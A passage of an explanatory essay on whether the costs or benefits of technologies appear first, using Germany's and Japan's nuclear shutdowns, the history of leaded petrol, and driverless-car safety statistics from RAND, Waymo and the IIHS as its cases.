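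Nuclear workers provide better evidence because they wear badges that record their doses. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed 309,932 of them in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, a unit that equals about one sievert for this kind of radiation. The average exposed worker had received about 0.02 gray, which implies an increase of about 1%. The increase per gray was, if anything, steeper among workers with less than 0.1 gray, which counts against a threshold near that level below which radiation does no harm. Below 0.02 gray the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and the average European's dose from Chernobyl was about one-fortieth of that.

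Replacing the 433 deaths with IARC's estimate of 16,000 raises nuclear power's death rate from 0.03 to 0.19 per terawatt-hour. Using 60,000, the highest published estimate that Our World in Data cites, raises it to 0.64. At that rate, coal would still be about forty times as deadly as nuclear power and gas more than four times, but nuclear power would no longer be as safe as wind and solar. Anyone who counts coal's deaths has a good reason to include these too, because both are estimated by multiplying a tiny personal risk by a very large population.

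### What replaced Germany's reactors

The cost of a phase-out depends on which power stations run instead, so average death rates do not show it. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and two more by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if those ten had stayed open.

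They had hourly output for individual power stations from 2015 to 2017, and hourly totals for each fuel from 2010. They used these data to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each station's output from information such as demand, weather, fuel prices and the station's own costs. They then predicted output for every hour twice, with and without the phase-out.

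Germany's phase-out cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a soft brown coal. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Hard coal caused about 80% of the harm, or roughly 31 deaths per terawatt-hour, close to the 25 in the general comparison.

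| Effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost, before rounding | 12.2 |

The largest item, the $8.7 billion cost of deaths, is based on a value of $7.9 million per death, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. Using $3 million instead lowers the net cost to $6.4 billion. A separate calculation using data from pollution monitors put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, but it counted only people living within 20 km of a power station. The climate item may also be too high. European power stations need permits to emit carbon dioxide, and the number of permits is limited, so some of the extra German emissions probably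 displaced emissions elsewhere.

In a revised version published in a journal, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. This is well below their first estimate, but air pollution still caused most of it. Their data now ran to 2019, and Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reported that the result held after allowing for faster investment in renewable power. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts the total at 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year since 2011. The higher rate may partly reflect the seven reactors that closed after 2017.

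### Evacuation and cold homes in Japan

More than 160,000 people left the area around Fukushima, some on official orders and others out of fear. Many spent months in crowded gyms and schools, and some had been moved out of hospitals and care homes. By September 2020 the Japanese government attributed 2,313 deaths to the stress and disruption of the evacuation, and only one to radiation. The tsunami had wrecked the same region, so the effects of the evacuation are hard to separate from those of the tsunami. Nobody knows how many people would have died of radiation if everyone had stayed, but the low doses people received suggest that a smaller evacuation would have saved lives.

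The shutdown of Japan's other reactors may also have killed people. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Each region had a single electricity company, and regulators allowed it to raise prices to cover the cost of imported fuel. Tokyo had drawn 28% of its power from reactors, and its prices rose by 38% between January 2011 and December 2014. In Okinawa, which had no reactors, prices rose by 14%.

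Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how higher electricity prices affected deaths. A 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%, and the response was clearer in winter. Most Japanese homes heat with electric air conditioners. Compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C, each additional hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, and the increase was larger where electricity cost more. They concluded that higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in these cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. They found no such effect in hot weather.

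Freezing hours are rare in most of Japan. The Tokyo region averaged 43 a year and Hokkaido, in the far north, about 2,000. Many northern homes use kerosene for heating, which might have distorted the result, but the finding held when Neidell and colleagues left out the northern cities. Expensive oil also caused part of the price rise, so the shutdown may not account for all the deaths.

The 21 cities hold 28% of the population, and scaling their 1,280 deaths up to the whole country gives more than 4,500. Neidell and colleagues compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015 and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. That conclusion depends on the scaling, because the deaths in the cities alone are slightly fewer than the accident's total. It is probably right, since some people elsewhere must also have cut back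 on heating, but the 4,500 figure is based on the assumption that they responded to prices and cold just as people in the big cities did.

### Dread, availability and omission

Jarvis and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015. Three lines of psychological research help explain why.

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked Americans to rate the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year, and their estimates for a disastrous year were about a hundred times higher. Slovic later found that people's ratings of hazards follow a pattern he called dread, which combines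 a feeling of lacking control with the possibility of catastrophe. Nuclear power scored extremely high on it. The first surveys came before Three Mile Island, so that accident did not create the fear.

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973), participants heard the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Tversky and Kahneman called this availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It may affect how people judge the risks of nuclear power, because nuclear accidents are easier to recall than deaths from power station smoke.

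After Fukushima, about 250,000 Germans demonstrated against nuclear power. The accident had not made German reactors more dangerous, but the demonstrators were not necessarily wrong to react to it. Japan was a rich country with skilled engineers, so the accident was some evidence about reactors in other rich countries.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. A parent who only wanted the child to live should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants refused vaccines with much lower risks, and among those who were reluctant, the highest acceptable risk averaged about 5 in 10,000. Participants answered similarly when they imagined setting policy for many children. Ritov and Baron attributed this to omission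 bias, the tendency to regard harm from an action as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) disputed their method and found much weaker signs of the bias, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Omission bias explains a refusal to build reactors better than a decision to close them. An official who approves a new plant feels responsible for an accident there, but not for the smoke from coal plants that were already running. This is similar to the drug regulator's fear of blame. But closing a working reactor is an action, which omission bias should discourage, so dread better explains Germany's closures.

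### Costs, catastrophes and replacements

Nuclear construction had serious problems that had little to do with fear. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". But the Congressional Budget Office found in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost on average about three times the original estimates. Growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Fear raised some of the costs by leading to stricter safety rules, but poor management and design changes during construction also raised them. Public opposition was weaker in France, yet its Flamanville 3 reactor started up in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its budget.

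The early forecasts of cheap power were therefore far too optimistic, the opposite of what the asymmetry claim predicts. But high construction costs are a much stronger reason not to build a reactor than to close an existing one. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that German reactors cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, and cite an estimate that extending their lives would have cost about €500 million per reactor.

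The possibility of a much worse accident is a stronger reason for closure, because average death rates only include accidents that have happened. For example, the failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people. Hydropower's death rate is 1.3 per terawatt-hour, but it would be 0.04 without that disaster, which an analyst working in 1974 could not have included. During the Fukushima accident, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people up to 250 km away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave.

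Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the phase-out. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors early would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany during those years would have to be one in three. They cite a study that gives a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which implies that its own chance of one over the 21 years was at most 1%.

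With the lower published cost of €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to about 10%, still at least ten times too high. At a 1% chance, an accident would have to cost about $7 trillion for closure to break even, roughly one and a half times Germany's annual output. Such a loss is hard to imagine, though perhaps not impossible in a densely populated country. Someone willing to pay heavily to avoid even a remote chance of national ruin could still favour closure, but would have to accept deaths from pollution every year in the meantime.

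The result also depends on what replaces the reactors. If new wind and solar power fills the whole gap, closing a reactor causes almost no deaths. But while coal plants are still running, the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead. Closing reactors after coal plants would therefore have saved more lives than closing them first, unless the phase-out persuaded voters to pay for renewable power. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out had brought a large increase in renewables, their estimate of its net cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year.

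### German and Japanese policy in 2026

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In March 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting nuclear power. Taiwan's national news agency, CNA (2026), reported that the older anti-nuclear generation firmly opposed the idea. In June a group of former plant managers and engineers told the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) in the trade publication World Nuclear News. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported in November that energy experts were also calling for a change of course.

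The German government wants a stake in Urenco, which enriches uranium for reactor fuel, but taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) suggests that the reasons are partly military. In December, Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) described Germany as the big open question in Europe's return to nuclear power.

Japan changed course sooner. Its first reactor restarted in August 2015, and by the end of 2025 operators had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the accident. In its February 2025 energy plan, the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of generating about 20% of electricity from it by 2040. In early 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first restart since 2011.

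Many Japanese reactors stayed intact while regulators checked their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, so Japan could still restart them. The value of that option has to be weighed against the deaths from cold. German operators, by contrast, have been dismantling their reactors, and each year of that work makes a restart more expensive.

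## Leaded petrol, where the benefits came first

Leaded petrol made cars run better as soon as motorists filled the tank, but its main harm, slightly lower intelligence in children and probably higher blood pressure in adults, took half a century to measure. Coal smoke similarly killed people for generations before anyone could estimate how many. Under the asymmetry claim, costs should appear before benefits, so leaded petrol is the strongest case against it.

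An engine gets more power from its fuel if it compresses the mixture harder before the spark. In the early 1920s ordinary petrol tended to ignite too soon under high compression, which made the engine knock. Researchers at General Motors (GM), led by Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley, had been looking for a remedy since 1916. On 9 December 1921 they found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knocking. The historian Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that treating a gallon cost a penny. Sales began in February 1923, and a month later Midgley calculated that the additive could capture 20% of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

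Kovarik disputes the company's later claim that nothing else would have worked. Blending 10 to 20% alcohol into petrol had the same effect, several firms sold blends with benzene, and Midgley himself had written about both in 1922. Without lead, drivers would therefore have used a somewhat more expensive fuel, and the benefit of lead was the difference in cost rather than the whole value of better engines.

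### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

Tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous to make than to burn in a car, because workers absorb the concentrated liquid through their skin and breathe its vapour. In late October 1924 five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 workers there had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Workers at a DuPont factory in the same state called it the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Counts of the dead at the three sites that handled the compound range from 11, which a campaigner gave in 1925, to Kovarik's 19.

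New York City, Philadelphia and several other places soon banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines reported that exhaust from leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. GM had paid for the study. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz found from the correspondence that the contract also let the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, approve the results before publication. Critics objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up.

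The US Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, argued that modern civilisation depended on motor fuel and called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, accepted that a company might control the danger inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

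Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 people, including 77 drivers who used leaded petrol, 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it, and comparison groups who did not. They found slight storage of lead and some damaged blood cells, but no obvious poisoning. In January 1926 they concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel.

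Even if none of the 134 exposed people in the study showed clear poisoning, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 45. The committee had studied working adults, some of whom had been exposed for two years, but no children. Aware of these limits, its members warned that longer use might lead to chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General. The government never carried out those studies, and Ethyl resumed production soon after the report.

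### Who had to prove what

When nobody knows whether a product is harmful, the burden of proof determines whether it can be sold. Under the American drug law of 1938, Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market because the company's evidence of safety was poor. No such law covered petrol, so companies could sell an additive unless somebody demonstrated harm. Henderson complained in a private letter that the authorities would prohibit nothing until it had killed a number of people. He wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it widely.

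Most health officials at the conference thought it unfair to ban the additive without firm proof, since it saved fuel and many experts expected oil to run short. One of them, Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, wrote privately that the case against lead applied equally to petrol itself and to many other hazards. The public did not know that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, but his argument does not depend on his motives. Henderson's rule would also have blocked some harmless products, so judging it requires counting false alarms across many hazards.

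The rule did most damage when combined with industry funding of the research. In 1922 a Public Health Service director opposed a government study because it might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry's data. After 1926 most of the work fell to Robert Kehoe, who was a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Kehoe's approach as a demand for hard facts before anybody acted, while the industry regulated itself. Kehoe held that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

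A company in that position profits for as long as the doubt lasts, and it also chooses the experiments that could end it. Independent research would have reduced this advantage even if the burden of proof had stayed on the critics. A rule like the drug law would also have reduced it, because officials could have rejected a weak study.

### Why the harm was hard to find

Lead accumulates in the body, so a short study of adults misses much of the effect. The most important harm, to children, is also hard to notice, because a child who loses three IQ points looks like any other child. Thalidomide's harm was easier to notice because the drug caused limb defects that are otherwise very rare.

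Detecting that loss requires a large study, because IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a three-point difference at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about 390 children in each of two groups, before they allow for differences in family income or parents' education. One group must also have little lead in its blood, and such children were hard to find by the 1930s, when most American petrol contained lead. The level Kehoe called "natural" was largely that of an already polluted population.

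Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, explains that effects researchers call clinically insignificant in one child can be a heavy burden across a population. If average IQ falls by three points and the spread of scores stays the same, the share of children scoring below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 3.6%, but none of the affected families could show that lead was the cause.

Discounting further reduces the weight given to this kind of harm. A toddler exposed to lead loses earnings mainly as an adult, while the saving on petrol is immediate and counts in full.

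### The evidence that ended it

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth, and found that lead from the surroundings contaminated his samples. In 1965 he published an article estimating that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had reviewed the article and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren, since teeth record past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background.

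Another technology, the catalytic converter, helped at least as much. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and car makers planned to meet the requirement with these converters, which stop working if the petrol contains lead. By then GM no longer had a stake in Ethyl, having sold its share in 1962. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut lead in stages. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The ruling reversed the burden of proof that had protected the additive for fifty years.

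The reductions then provided the missing evidence. National surveys showed average blood lead falling as refiners used less lead, and rising each summer, when people drove more. Less lead in tinned food could explain a long decline but not the summer peaks. Experiments traced lead from petrol into people's blood by using petrol with a distinctive mix of lead isotopes. Together, these studies suggested that petrol had supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

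In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10. Agency economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues estimated the effects for 1986 in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985).

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Benefit: less medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
| Benefit: less wear on exhausts, spark plugs and oil | 914 |
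| Benefit: less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Benefit: better fuel economy | 187 |
| Benefit: lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |

The estimated benefits of cutting lead in petrol were about 13 times the cost. Three-quarters of those benefits depended on new findings about lead and blood pressure, and most of that share came from 5,160 avoided deaths valued at $1 million each. The EPA considered the findings too recent to rely on. Without them, the benefits were about three times the cost, not counting any value for preventing lasting damage to children's intelligence.

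The refining cost also measures what lead was still worth, because refiners saved that amount by using it. That saving was about the same as the cost of treating and teaching the affected children. It was also smaller than the $1.1 billion that drivers would save on maintenance and fuel without lead, so by this estimate leaded petrol cost motorists more than it saved them, even leaving health aside. Many still chose it because it was cheaper at the pump, and about 15% of the cars that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded. The comparison applies to 1980s refineries, and doing without lead would have cost relatively more in the 1920s.

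The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, though aircraft and some other users could still buy it. In 2002, 117 countries still allowed it. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's announcement, *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), road use ended worldwide when filling stations in Algeria stopped selling it in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

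### Counting the lost IQ points

The most cited estimate of the total damage to Americans comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood-lead readings of 11,616 children aged one to five from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No representative readings exist for earlier years, so they calculated how the share of children at each level varied with leaded petrol sales from 1976 to 1993, and used that relationship to estimate levels in 1940–1975 from sales in those years. They then multiplied the number of people at each level by the IQ loss that earlier research associated with that level.

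Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

The prediction for the years before 1976 is the weakest step, because it assumes that each ton of lead in petrol always raised blood lead by the same amount. By the 1970s lead had been building up in city soil for decades, so the method may exaggerate the exposure of children born in the 1940s. It may also miss children exposed to lead from paint or pipes. The total covers lead from every source, although writers often attribute all of it to petrol. If petrol supplied about half of the lead, it probably caused somewhat less than half of the loss, because the first few micrograms do the most damage.

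The IQ figures are based on a 2005 analysis by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which pooled seven studies and found no threshold below which lead was harmless. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the analysis used whichever blood measurement was most strongly linked to IQ, and that the link might partly reflect differences between families. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) pointed out in their reply, *Lead and IQ in Children*, that the investigators, who then included Ernhart, had agreed on that rule in advance. Agreeing in advance limits the number of tests, but choosing the strongest of several measurements can still inflate the result. The true loss could be well below 824 million points and still amount to hundreds of millions.

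### The worker deaths as an early cost

Leaded petrol killed men within months of its first sale, and newspapers named them. Cities and states banned the fuel within days of the Bayway deaths, New York City kept its ban for more than three years, and production stopped for over nine months. This fits the asymmetry claim, under which visible deaths lead to restriction, but the restrictions were temporary.

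The deaths also directed attention to the wrong danger. People asked whether motorists and garage workers would go mad like the men at Bayway, and the committee correctly answered that they would not. This reassured the public about acute poisoning, but slow poisoning needed a different study. The early victims also accounted for only a tiny part of the total harm. Schwartz and colleagues' estimate for 1986 alone implies more than 250 times as many deaths as the highest count for the factories, although it depends on the blood-pressure findings.

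The harms were no harder to foresee than the benefits. According to Kovarik, Midgley's forecast of $36 million a year was too low by a factor of ten within a decade, so the sellers underestimated their gain. Henderson correctly described the kind of harm in 1925, because doctors already knew that lead was a cumulative poison. He could not have said how large the harm would be, and officials acted as if it were zero.

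### What decides which side is slow

Three features largely determine whether a technology's benefits or its harms are slow to appear. The first is whether anyone can charge for the benefit. Ethyl could charge for its additive from the first gallon, so it had a reason to measure the benefit and defend it. When a reactor replaced a coal plant, nobody could charge for the heart attacks it prevented.

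Timing also depends on whether effects accumulate. Lead builds up in bones and soil, so the harm grows after each sale and continues after sales stop, whereas a car crash does its damage at once. Benefits can also accumulate, as they did when factories gradually reorganised around electric motors, and then they arrive more slowly than the costs.

Doctors can notice even a rare harm if its symptoms are distinctive. Thalidomide, like leaded petrol, had an immediate benefit and a company that profited from selling it, but doctors could recognise its victims at birth. They identified the cause about four years after the drug first went on sale, while American regulators took fifty years to order the first cuts in lead in petrol.

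## Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

It is easy to tell when a crash involves driverless technology, because nobody was at the wheel and the operator's name is usually on the side of the car, but a crash the car avoids leaves nothing to report. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, estimated that its driverless taxis prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were covering more than 4 million miles a week.

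If the cars are safer than human drivers, the benefit begins with the first mile but is small while there are few cars. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers about 0.007% of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. At the average American death rate per mile, two or three people a year would die if humans drove the same distance, so a fleet that was 80% safer would save about two lives a year. The argument about waiting is therefore mostly about the decades in which the cars would spread.

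### The RAND model

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many more people would die under a strict safety rule for driverless cars. They compared a policy that allowed sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that delayed sales until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths for each year with and without driverless cars. The user, not the model, supplies the assumptions, including how fast driverless cars spread and improve, whether they make people travel more, how much safer ordinary cars become, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought.

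They ran 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them.

| | Allow when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Starting early saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over the long term, and in most scenarios over the short term.

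If driverless cars are always safer than the drivers they replace, they save lives as soon as they are used, so waiting can save more lives overall only if it makes the cars improve or spread much faster. Kalra and Groves assumed that waiting would slow improvement, because the software learns from the miles it drives. They thought it implausible that small test fleets could improve quickly without wide use.

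A simplified version shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and driverless cars, once on sale, take over another 2% of all miles each year until they reach 80%. If they go on sale at once and improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer over 15 years, they save about 840,000 lives in 50 years. If testing alone takes 20 years to produce a car that is 90% safer, waiting for that car saves only about 320,000 lives over the same 50 years. If testing takes five years, waiting saves about 720,000. Waiting therefore saves about 520,000 fewer lives than immediate sale in the first case and 120,000 fewer in the second, and the only difference between the two cases is how fast engineers are assumed to learn from small fleets.

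Waymo's experience suggests that driverless cars can improve quite fast. After about 50 million driverless miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the company had not sold any cars to the public. But it reached that record partly by carrying passengers without a driver in a few cities, which a strict rule might have prevented.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

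### How many miles a safety test takes

A regulator who sets a safety threshold also needs a way to tell when a car has met it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. If a car has a chance *F* of a death in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*Fn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, that chance must be at most 1 in 20, so

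*n* = ln(20)/*F*.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is ln(20), or about 3, divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

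Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate could fail this test, because it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. With one death, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is no worse than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate close to the human one to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which takes about 8.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far. A regulator would need to narrow the margin to 10% to apply the 10% rule, which takes four times as many miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, but measuring their rate to within 10% would still take about 500 million miles. The permissive rule is therefore hard to apply before the cars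 are in wide use.

### Waymo's record

If a driverless car is much safer than human drivers, the difference can be detected sooner. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Its figures appear below with those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

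| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| IIHS: serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

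The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury rate was 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rates Waymo used for comparison were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

The human group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, as well as people driving old cars. Waymo can't compare itself with sober drivers only, because nobody records how many miles they drive. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo did allow for the age of cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

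The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is the best check on Waymo's own analysis. The researchers read the official reports of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies must report even light scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. About a fifth of the crashes met that test, 64 of them involving Waymo cars with no human driver. This judgement is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo and did not add unreported human crashes to the comparison.

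About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so nobody inside them could be injured. If crashes of unknown severity count as injuries, Waymo's injury rate was about 75% lower than that of human drivers. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others did, it would have been about 66% lower, so the empty cars explain a small part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo this way because other companies do not publish enough data on their mileage, so these results cannot be used to judge whether those companies' cars are safe.

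Deaths are much harder to judge. Waymo has driven close to 275 million miles, but the formula applies only if nobody died, and the human death rate it uses includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test its death rate, and it does not report deaths separately. Its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, where human drivers would have had 58.

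In the four cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a rough estimate for Waymo's distance is six fatal crashes. If at most one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the chance of so few at the human rate would be less than 2%. If two were fatal, the chance would be about 6%. The evidence on deaths is encouraging, but it depends on the details of one or two crashes.

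### Cruise in 2023 and the freeways in 2026

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

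The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about the safety of its technology, so the suspension is not a clear case of one visible injury outweighing many invisible benefits. A regulator that can't trust a company's reports has a reason to suspend it whatever its average crash rate. Outsiders couldn't calculate that rate either, because Cruise did not publish its mileage in enough detail.

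Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 to bar it from the state's freeways, calling its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). There had been similar incidents before, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

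The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. The pause affected five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

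Waymo's published safety comparison covers only ordinary streets, so the DMV was not ignoring a good freeway record when it closed the freeways to Waymo's cars. The company says it has still driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The incidents also showed a risk that an average can hide. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, as three of them did at the same closure. A car that drives into a work zone could kill several workers, so the regulator had a good reason to act before anybody was hurt.

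The restriction was also much narrower than the one on Cruise. Waymo kept its city service and could continue to collect evidence there, an example of permission that grows or shrinks in stages. The direct effect on deaths was probably tiny, since by the estimate above even a year without the whole fleet would lead to about two more deaths. The effect would be larger only if the restriction lasted long enough to slow the spread of the cars.

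### How safe people want the cars to be

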